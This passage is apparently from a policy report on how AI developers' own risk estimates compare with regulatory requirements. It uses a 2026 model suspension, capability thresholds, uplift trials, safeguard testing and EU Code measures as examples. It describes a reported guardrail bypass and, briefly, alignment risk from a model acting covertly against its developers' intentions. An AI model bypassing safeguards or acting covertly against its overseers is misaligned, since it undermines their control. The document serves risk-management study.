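# Reconciling a developer's internal AI risk estimates with external safety requirements

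## The internal estimate, the external requirement and the gap between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, assess how dangerous each model is before they release it. Governments, regulators and outside evaluators also set conditions for release and run their own tests. A developer may think a model is safe enough when an authority does not, or may worry about a model that meets every legal condition. Reconciling the developer's estimate with the external requirements means finding out why they differ and deciding what the developer should do about it.

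### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 such a disagreement took a commercial model off the market for almost three weeks. On 9 June the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came in a letter from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

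Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains why the company judged Fable 5 safe to release. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities a developer has blocked. Anthropic considered the remaining risk comparable to that of models already on the market. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a way around the guardrails that would give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

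Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

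Most of the technical detail here comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. The company says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, also reports that the centre evaluated both sets, but does not report its conclusion. The public record therefore does not show who judged the risk better. The two sides also seem to have been answering different questions. Anthropic asked how much the bypass added to what people could already do with other models, while the government, if Gold's account is right, asked whether it unlocked abilities that Anthropic had meant to withhold.

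### What each side is stating

An internal risk estimate is an organisation's own judgement, in numbers or words, of how likely and how severe a harm is. Estimates in words are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in probabilities. That developer defines severe harm quite precisely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not say how probable such an event would have to be before the company called the risk too high.

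An external requirement is a limit, test, process or disclosure that a law, a supervisor or a code the developer has signed imposes on it. A developer's safety framework sets out its thresholds, its assessments and the safeguards each threshold triggers. The framework is internal unless a law or code binds the developer to it.

### Four kinds of requirement

External requirements take four forms: a numerical risk limit, a capability threshold, a required process and a required disclosure. The form determines what counts as a gap between the requirement and the developer's internal estimate.

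A numerical risk limit is the easiest kind of requirement to compare with an estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and the regulator regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A nuclear operator that estimated its own risk at 1 in 50,000 per plant-year would be at a fifth of the unacceptable level and twenty times the broadly acceptable one. This comparison works only if both numbers refer to the same harm and the same unit of exposure. Comparing a figure per flight-hour with a figure per year, for example, requires the number of hours flown in that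 year.

Frontier AI has few robust methods for estimating risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes this to the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures and the difficulty of modelling how society and technology interact. Still, its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as a potentially more direct basis for decisions if such methods become available.

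Developers and regulators mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary, for example the ability to give substantial help to somebody building a biological weapon. Ability is a proxy for risk, and the two are not in the same unit. An invented example shows why. Say that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model for a certain attack, that the safeguards fail against 1 in 100 of them, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who get through goes on to cause the harm. The expected number of harmful events is

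1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year,

or about one a century. If the developer now restricts the model to vetted partners, among whom only ten people would try, the figure falls to 0.0001 per year. The risk has dropped by a factor of 100 and the model's ability has not changed at all. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a real instance of one model released under two sets of conditions, with a different risk attached to each.

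A developer can therefore be right that the risk is low even when the model has crossed the threshold. A genuine disagreement arises when the developer and an outside evaluator reach different conclusions about the model's ability, perhaps because one of them put more effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. They may also agree on the ability but disagree about where the threshold should be, and further testing of the model will not resolve that. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are.

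The term "capability threshold" is also ambiguous. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out that some practitioners include the adequacy of safeguards in it, while others mean ability alone. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model, they must fall on the same side of any cyber threshold based on ability alone, but they can fall on opposite sides of one that also counts safeguards.

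The mismatch of units already appears in formal documents. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justifying them and adding safety margins. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) places that commitment beside Anthropic's framework at the time, which expressed the boundary of acceptable risk as a set of capability thresholds for weapons and for autonomous AI research, so a regulator who wanted a level of risk would have received a list of capabilities.

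A required process is a step the developer must carry out whatever result it expects. For example, the EU AI Act requires model evaluations for the most capable general-purpose models. Jacobs reports that, under a recent executive order, the US federal government asks companies for access to their models 30 days before public release. If that request became mandatory, a developer that gave only ten days' access would fall twenty days short, even if it correctly believed the model was harmless. Compliance would depend only on whether the developer did what was required, so there would be no conflicting risk measurements to reconcile.

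A disclosure rule requires the developer to report what it knows. Signatories of the EU Code, for example, must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before they place it on the market. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought companies should disclose publicly when they exceed a threshold. A pure disclosure rule puts no ceiling on risk, so the gap to look for is between the estimate the developer holds and the one it files. A developer can comply by honestly reporting an alarming estimate, but it breaches the rule if it files a reassuring one that its own staff do not believe.

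The order of 12 June 2026 fits none of these forms neatly. It cut off access, and by Anthropic's account the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic therefore had no stated limit to compare with its own estimate. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's current proposal scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it. A common scale would at least let a company and a government describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms, even when they disagree about it.

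Two statements about risk may not be comparable, because they can start from different baselines. Traditional safety management separates inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Many AI developers now use marginal risk, the increase over a chosen baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on the basis of marginal risk. This is reasonable for a single release but has a known weakness over many. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the one before, the total can more than double after eight releases without any single increase looking large.

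### Explaining, correcting and complying

A developer that receives an unfavourable outside result has three jobs, which are easily confused. The first is to explain why the result differs from its own estimate, for example because the test or the baseline was different. The second is to correct the estimate if the evidence shows it was wrong. The third is to comply with the requirement by changing the model, the safeguards or the release. If the requirement is law, the developer must comply whether or not it agrees.

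In June 2026, Anthropic kept its internal risk estimate fairly clearly separate from its compliance with the external requirement. It explained the difference between the two by running the reported tasks on weaker models. It did not change its estimate and continued to describe the bypass as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. It still complied, first by withdrawing both models and later by adding a safeguard that was hardly needed by its own estimate of the risk. Throughout, it argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

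A company that confuses these jobs may treat a persuasive explanation as permission to release, which only the authority can give. It may also revise its estimate to match the authority's verdict each time it complies. The estimate then adds no information to the verdict, and nobody can check later whether the company or the authority was closer to the truth.

Corrections also need scrutiny. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A developer that looks for mistakes only after an unfavourable outside result will mostly find mistakes whose correction helps it. To avoid this bias, it needs to look just as hard when the result is favourable.

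### Four possible combinations

If each side's judgement is either acceptable or not acceptable, there are four combinations. Where the external requirement is for a process or a disclosure, "acceptable" on the external side means that the developer has met it.

| | External side: acceptable | External side: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: acceptable** | Release may go ahead, with continued testing | Comply, explain the difference, recheck the estimate |
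| **Developer: not acceptable** | Hold the release or add safeguards, and tell the authority what its requirement misses | Hold the release until the model meets both standards |

Three of the four cases call for action before release. Where both sides find the risk acceptable, no special step is needed, but both may have relied on the same tests and so have the same blind spots. US government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet a single new report was enough to prompt the order three days after launch.

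The least discussed case is when the developer finds the risk unacceptable but the external requirement would allow the release. This can easily happen, since requirements cover only what their drafters thought of. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note that capability-based criteria suit some risks poorly, such as risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance on tests does not reveal them. Outsiders may never hear of such a case unless a disclosure rule brings it out, whereas a company that loses revenue because an authority blocks its release has a strong reason to publicize the disagreement.

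Even if the developer and the authority both find the risk unacceptable, they may disagree about its size. A new safeguard could then satisfy the authority but leave the risk above the developer's own limit, or meet the developer's limit without satisfying the authority. The model is ready only when it meets both standards.

### Why banking is the main comparison

Banks face the same problem in numerical form. A bank with $100 of loans might have funded them with $92 from depositors and other lenders, whom it must repay in full, and $8 from its owners, which is called capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the owners bear the loss and the depositors are still safe. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the owners' money is gone and the bank is $2 short of what it owes. The bank has lent out the $8 along with the rest rather than keeping it as cash. Capital protects depositors because the owners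 cannot demand it back.

How much capital a bank needs depends on how large its losses could be. *Economic Capital and the Assessment of Capital Adequacy*, a 2004 article from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, gives the example of a borrower with a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default, so its expected loss is 40 cents on every $100. The bank covers expected losses from its ordinary income, by charging enough interest. Capital is for losses beyond those, and the bank's managers decide how far beyond by setting a confidence level. At 99.97%, they accept a 3 in 10,000 chance that the bank will become insolvent in the next twelve months. The amount of capital that the bank's own model calculates for the chosen level is its economic capital, and the amount that regulators require it to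 hold is its regulatory capital.

Banking is the main comparison for AI because bank supervisors have allowed some firms' own models to help set the legal requirement. Under the revised Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital published in 2004, the minimum relies heavily on a bank's own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. That gives a bank a reason to grade its loans generously, since a lower risk estimate lowers the requirement. The bank's internal estimate and the requirement are still distinct, as the FDIC stresses, but both are in dollars, so a bank and its supervisor can calculate the gap and trace its causes. The comparison is weakest on data, because a bank can draw default rates from its own past loans, while AI developers have no such history for the catastrophic harms that concern regulators most.

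## How an AI developer estimates the risk of its own model

An AI developer has no record of past catastrophes, so it has to estimate risk from separate pieces of evidence. It describes how the harm could happen, tests whether the model has the necessary abilities, studies whether people do better with the model than without it, and tries to break its own safeguards. Then it judges how much risk remains. Signatories of the EU Code must make such an estimate, and other developers make one under their own frameworks.

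### Describing the harm

A risk estimate starts with a harm scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, target and method. One example is a moderately skilled criminal group that breaks into a small company's network and encrypts its files for ransom. But Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

A developer's risk estimate depends on which attacker it assumes, because the same model can help some attackers much more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence on biological misuse, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on what it learns. State programmes are already capable, so they may gain little in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more in their hands.

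The developer then splits the scenario into steps. If an attack needs every step to succeed, its overall probability is the product of the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing that step after completing the ones before it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an attack has four steps with chances of 50%, 50%, 20% and 1%. The product is 0.05%. A model that made the first step certain would double this to 0.1%. A model that made the first three steps certain would raise it to 1% and no further, because the last step sets the ceiling.

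*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this structure to biological attacks, which it divides into six stages from planning to evading detection. Language models help mostly with the stages where the obstacle is information, and less with those that depend on materials and practical laboratory skill. The paper also raises the risk estimate when an attacker has several routes through a stage, because counting only the best route would understate the risk. Any one route is enough, so two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

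### Testing what the model can do

A capability evaluation measures whether the model can perform the steps in the scenario. In cyber security, one of the more realistic tests is a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

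Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues list models that fail all ten attempts at below 5%, but ten failures alone cannot support that figure, because by the same calculation the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%.

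The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance on this test by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a small budget will therefore measure less ability than an attacker with a larger budget would find. Even a test with a large budget is only a proxy for real-world crime. The proxies are weaker in biology, because most tests cover planning and knowledge of the literature, while the later stages, which may be the most consequential, have no agreed test for AI.

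### Measuring whether people do better with it

A model can answer hard questions and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In human uplift studies, researchers give one group of people the model and another group something else, such as ordinary internet access, then measure how much better the group with the model does. This improvement is called uplift.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those with only the internet. With so few completions, the comparison can hardly show whether the models helped or hindered. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models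 made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

Trials that developers run before a release can be very small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either a pre-launch version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because if one person in ten scores above zero, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to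 about 44%. The result is consistent with the developer's conclusion, but also with a model that helps a substantial minority of novices.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such results directly, because some studies use written questions, others computer analyses and others laboratory work. A model may help with a written plan but not a working experiment, or the reverse, so combining the results into one estimate could be misleading.

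### Testing the safeguards

Developers test safeguards to estimate how many would-be attackers can reach the abilities they have blocked. Test results usually come as a rate per request, but estimating risk requires a rate per attacker, and the two can differ greatly. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and an attacker tries 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. The developer may ban the account after the third try, which lowers the figure, or the attacker may find a trick that works every time, which raises it.

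Attackers can also bypass the filter. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need: how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often monitoring misses misuse, how easily attackers take over legitimate accounts, and how well the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could use to run it without any safeguards. They warn that public figures may not exist for every item. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve developers' frameworks and found none with a measurable safeguard target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

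### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt a certain attack and try to use the model for it. The safeguards fail against 10% of them. An attempt without the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, and an attempt with it succeeds 0.5% of the time. The number of extra successful attacks is

20 × 0.10 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.008 per year,

or one every 125 years. If the developer had set a hypothetical limit of 0.001 extra attacks per year, the model would be at eight times the limit. To turn this into expected harm, the developer multiplies by the damage per attack. An attack that would kill 1,000 people on average gives eight expected deaths a year.

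Without the model, 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, give an expected 0.02 successes a year. The model raises this to 0.028. The limit in the example applies only to the increase of 0.008. If it applied to the total, it would have been exceeded before the model existed.

| Change to one input | Extra attacks per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 8 |
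| 5 attempts a year, not 20 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Safeguards fail against 1%, not 10% | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Success with the model is 0.2%, not 0.5% | 0.002 | 2 |
| Success with the model is 2%, not 0.5% | 0.038 | 38 |
| Success without the model is 0.4%, not 0.1% | 0.002 | 2 |
| The model attracts 10 more people, who give up if blocked | 0.013 | 13 |

Of these changes, only better safeguards bring the model under the limit. The estimated risk is directly proportional to the number of attempts and the failure rate of the safeguards. It also depends on the difference between the two success rates, so a developer can lower its estimate of the added risk by arguing that attackers were already quite capable without the model. That argument may be correct, but it would mean the world is more dangerous even without the model.

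Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the estimates for the number of attempts, the failure rate and the rise in success were each a third of the true value, the true figure would be 0.216, or 216 times the limit. If each estimate were three times the true value, the true figure would be about 0.0003, well under the limit.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much uncertainty in one input can change the risk estimate. If the developer applied the trial's estimated ratio of 1.4 to the 0.1% base rate, the extra risk would be 0.0008 a year, just inside the limit. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, the extra risk would be about 0.0032, more than three times the limit. At the bottom, the model would slightly reduce the number of attacks. The interval is for a single typical task. If an attack contained two such tasks and the same ratio applied to both, the interval would widen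 to between 0.55 and 6.9.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer should estimate risk despite this much uncertainty, but should use the estimate mainly to decide where to set its capability thresholds. They recommend that the developer first set a limit on risk. It then builds a risk model, which maps how the AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer makes release decisions mainly by testing the AI model against it.

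In the invented example, with 20 attempts a year and safeguards that fail against 10% of attackers, a limit of 0.001 allows the success rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. The developer would ask experts which test score corresponds to a success rate of 0.15% and set its threshold at that score. If the safeguards failed against only 1% of attackers, the success rate could rise to 0.6%, and the model could be considerably more capable before it needed further measures.

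The argument for starting from risk is that risk is what society cares about. A limit in deaths or dollars lets a company treat cyber and biological dangers equally strictly, whereas thresholds written separately for each may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing the results that whatever it found is acceptable. Developers that ask only whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, may set thresholds that are too strict.

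Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on risk directly because there is a lack of past incidents and because knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable. The method is also subjective, so a company can easily produce an estimate below the limit. One remedy they suggest is to give each step of the scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the total. They conclude that, until estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

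This compromise depends on capability thresholds being easier to apply than risk limits, which is doubtful in biology. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company admits that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses this threshold. A threshold loses much of its practical advantage if the developer that wrote it cannot tell when a model has crossed it. Koessler and colleagues' method might help here, since deriving the threshold from a stated risk would at least define how much help is "significant".

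### What the quantitative models have added

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, little published work put numbers on the steps between a test score and a harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early attempt. It set out a scenario for cyberattacks on large companies with the number of attackers, the number of attempts, three probabilities of success and the amount of damage, but it estimated only one of the probabilities.

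In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a fuller version, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with nine models of different cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. The researchers drew thousands of random values from the ranges to obtain a distribution for the total damage.

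The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters for developers, because laboratory tests mostly help estimate the chance of success, and developers are least able to measure the factors that experts disagree about most.

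Because expert panels are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than the model did, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. The other eight scenarios had no human panel for comparison, although a human expert reviewed the model's values for plausibility. The main finding, that AI at the level of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, is therefore tentative, and the researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

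In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared a risk estimate with a limit. They calculate expected harm as attempts × probability of success × harm per success, subtract the harm expected without AI, and adjust for how the developer releases the model. If a model as capable as Mythos Preview were available to anyone through a public interface, they estimate it would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Their reference point is $1 billion, taken from a California law's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below that, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with open public access.

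The $68 billion is an estimate, and the researchers chose most of its inputs themselves. It depends on an estimate of existing cybercrime of $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. The Californian figure also refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes such as phishing. The comparison still holds up in one respect, because removing all of the small crimes leaves about $18 billion. For trusted access, where the developer vets its customers, the result of the comparison depends on the assumptions.

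Anterola and colleagues declined to give a number for biology because they found the evidence too thin. The models have made it easier to see which assumption drives a result and where two estimates differ, but they have not yet produced a figure that a developer could defend to a supervisor as its actual level of risk.

### How developers word their conclusions

In practice, developers state their final judgement of a model's risk in words. The wording determines which safeguards apply, and it is often all that an outsider can compare with a safety requirement.

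OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level, and in September it designated the model Critical.

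"Cannot rule out" means that the tests failed to show that the model was safe, which would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance of Critical ability was 5% or 60%. The later designation, by contrast, puts the model in the category. OpenAI had used the cautious form before, when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it did not have definitive evidence that the model met the definition. With this kind of precaution, the developer can apply safeguards before it has proof, but outsiders can't tell how likely it thinks the danger is.

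Anthropic made a similar pair of judgements about biology in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5*, the model's system card, the company treats Fable 5 as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2, which concerns weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It calls the second finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That finding depends on how one reads CB-2, which also refers to "significant" help. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic had conceded in April that many models already meet this wording if it is taken literally. The company considers the literal reading a poor guide to the risk it has in mind and expects to revise the text.

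Changing the text also has drawbacks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic raised a threshold while presenting the change as a clarification. A model that stays below the new threshold may already have crossed the old one, and a reader of the finding cannot tell whether it has.

Anthropic also rates alignment risk, the danger that a model itself acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It assessed this risk as very low for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, largely by comparing the model with Fable 5, whose risk it had already assessed as very low. It found that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies, and that the model's ability to act covertly does not reduce the company's confidence. *Claude Opus 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the qualification that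 the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

The rating scale is imprecise. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic called the alignment risk "low", but the Opus 5 card describes the same assessment as "very low". This may just be loose summarising, but the discrepancy would have been obvious if the ratings were percentages. The risks being rated can also change. For Claude Opus 4.8, two months before Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low given our current mitigations". That conclusion covers more dangers than alignment and takes safeguards into account, so the change from "low" to "very low" does not show that risk fell.

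Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work than a full assessment, and it is sound if the earlier model's assessment was thorough. However, any mistake in that assessment carries over to every later model judged this way.

Two companies can look at similar evidence and have different duties under their own rules. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step network attack, but Anterola and colleagues note that it triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, which by then had no cyber threshold.

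### How much the written frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much of this process developers promise to carry out. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets in exemplary detail. Vague phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

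The total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 51%. Its weakest area would be analysis, at 28%. None of the twelve frameworks states acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, and none gives probability or severity scores for its risk models.

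The scores measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might do careful work that its framework doesn't mention. A company also gets credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so it can score well with a threshold that is far too high.

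The ranking depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, at 21% to 20%, but the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model documentation, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third of the twelve. The researchers publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Anthropic's result is out of date because the company replaced the assessed version of its framework in February 2026.

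## What laws and codes require of an AI developer's estimate

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable AI models to assess the most serious risks and explain how they manage them. New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of the three sets a maximum level of risk, so the developer sets its own limit, justifies it and then has to keep to it. The EU rules specify in some detail how a developer should use its risk estimate to make decisions, while the two state laws leave most of this to the developer.

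### A binding duty and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against digital and physical attack.

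Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much or how thorough an assessment must be. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which consists of commitments divided into numbered measures. One of the experts maintains an unofficial copy of the full text, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

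Developers choose whether to sign the Code, but Article 55 binds them either way, and a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Regulators do not have to assume that a developer following the Code complies with the Act, although CSET writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity". The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and the Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code gives signatories a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Commission can still find that they have broken the Act. A signatory that departs from one measure has not automatically broken Article 55.

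### Estimating probability and severity

A signatory first lists the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as records of past incidents. Measure 3.4 then requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art.

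The estimate may be in numbers or words. The Code's examples run from a single label, such as "moderate", to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. If a developer puts the chance of an incident at 1% to 2% a year and the damage at €1 billion to €5 billion, a regulator can calculate that the expected damage is between €10 million and €100 million a year. A developer that writes "unlikely" and "high impact" may have the same risk in mind, but the regulator can't calculate expected damage from those labels.

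### Setting the limit and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing it with systemic risk tiers that the developer defines. These tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. Other measures, including risk estimates, are optional additions to the definition. The developer may use a different kind of criterion only if the risk is outside the compulsory four and tiers are unsuitable.

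A developer can therefore estimate a risk as probability and severity and still set its limit by the model's abilities alone. It must then explain in writing how applying its tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could question each step if the developer derived its tier from a risk limit, as in the invented example in the previous section. It would have little to examine if the developer only stated that the score is safe.

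The framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, so reaching a tier does not in itself make a model unacceptable.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for changes in the risk after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and for safeguards that attackers get around. In a hypothetical case, a tier begins at a score of 50% on a cyber test and a new model scores 38%. Outside testers have sometimes got scores 8 points higher from the developer's models than its own staff did, and the developer expects updates to add as much as 6 points. Together these bring the score to 52%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. Adding both allowances in full may be too cautious, because the two errors might not occur together. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the developer has to defend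 the one it picks.

This freedom lets two companies treat the same result differently. If both companies' models score 50%, but one company set its tier at 40% and the other at 60%, only the first has to apply the next level of safeguards. Both may comply with the Code if they can justify their tiers. Looser tiers are less burdensome, which gives every company a reason to set them.

CSET answers that the developer sets its criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. This gives some protection, but Measure 1.3 allows a developer to update its framework. The developer must record how and why it made each change and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. Anthropic, for example, plans to reword its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons. If the company uses that threshold as a tier under the Code, the record will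 let the AI Office compare the two versions and judge whether the new wording clarifies the limit or raises it.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

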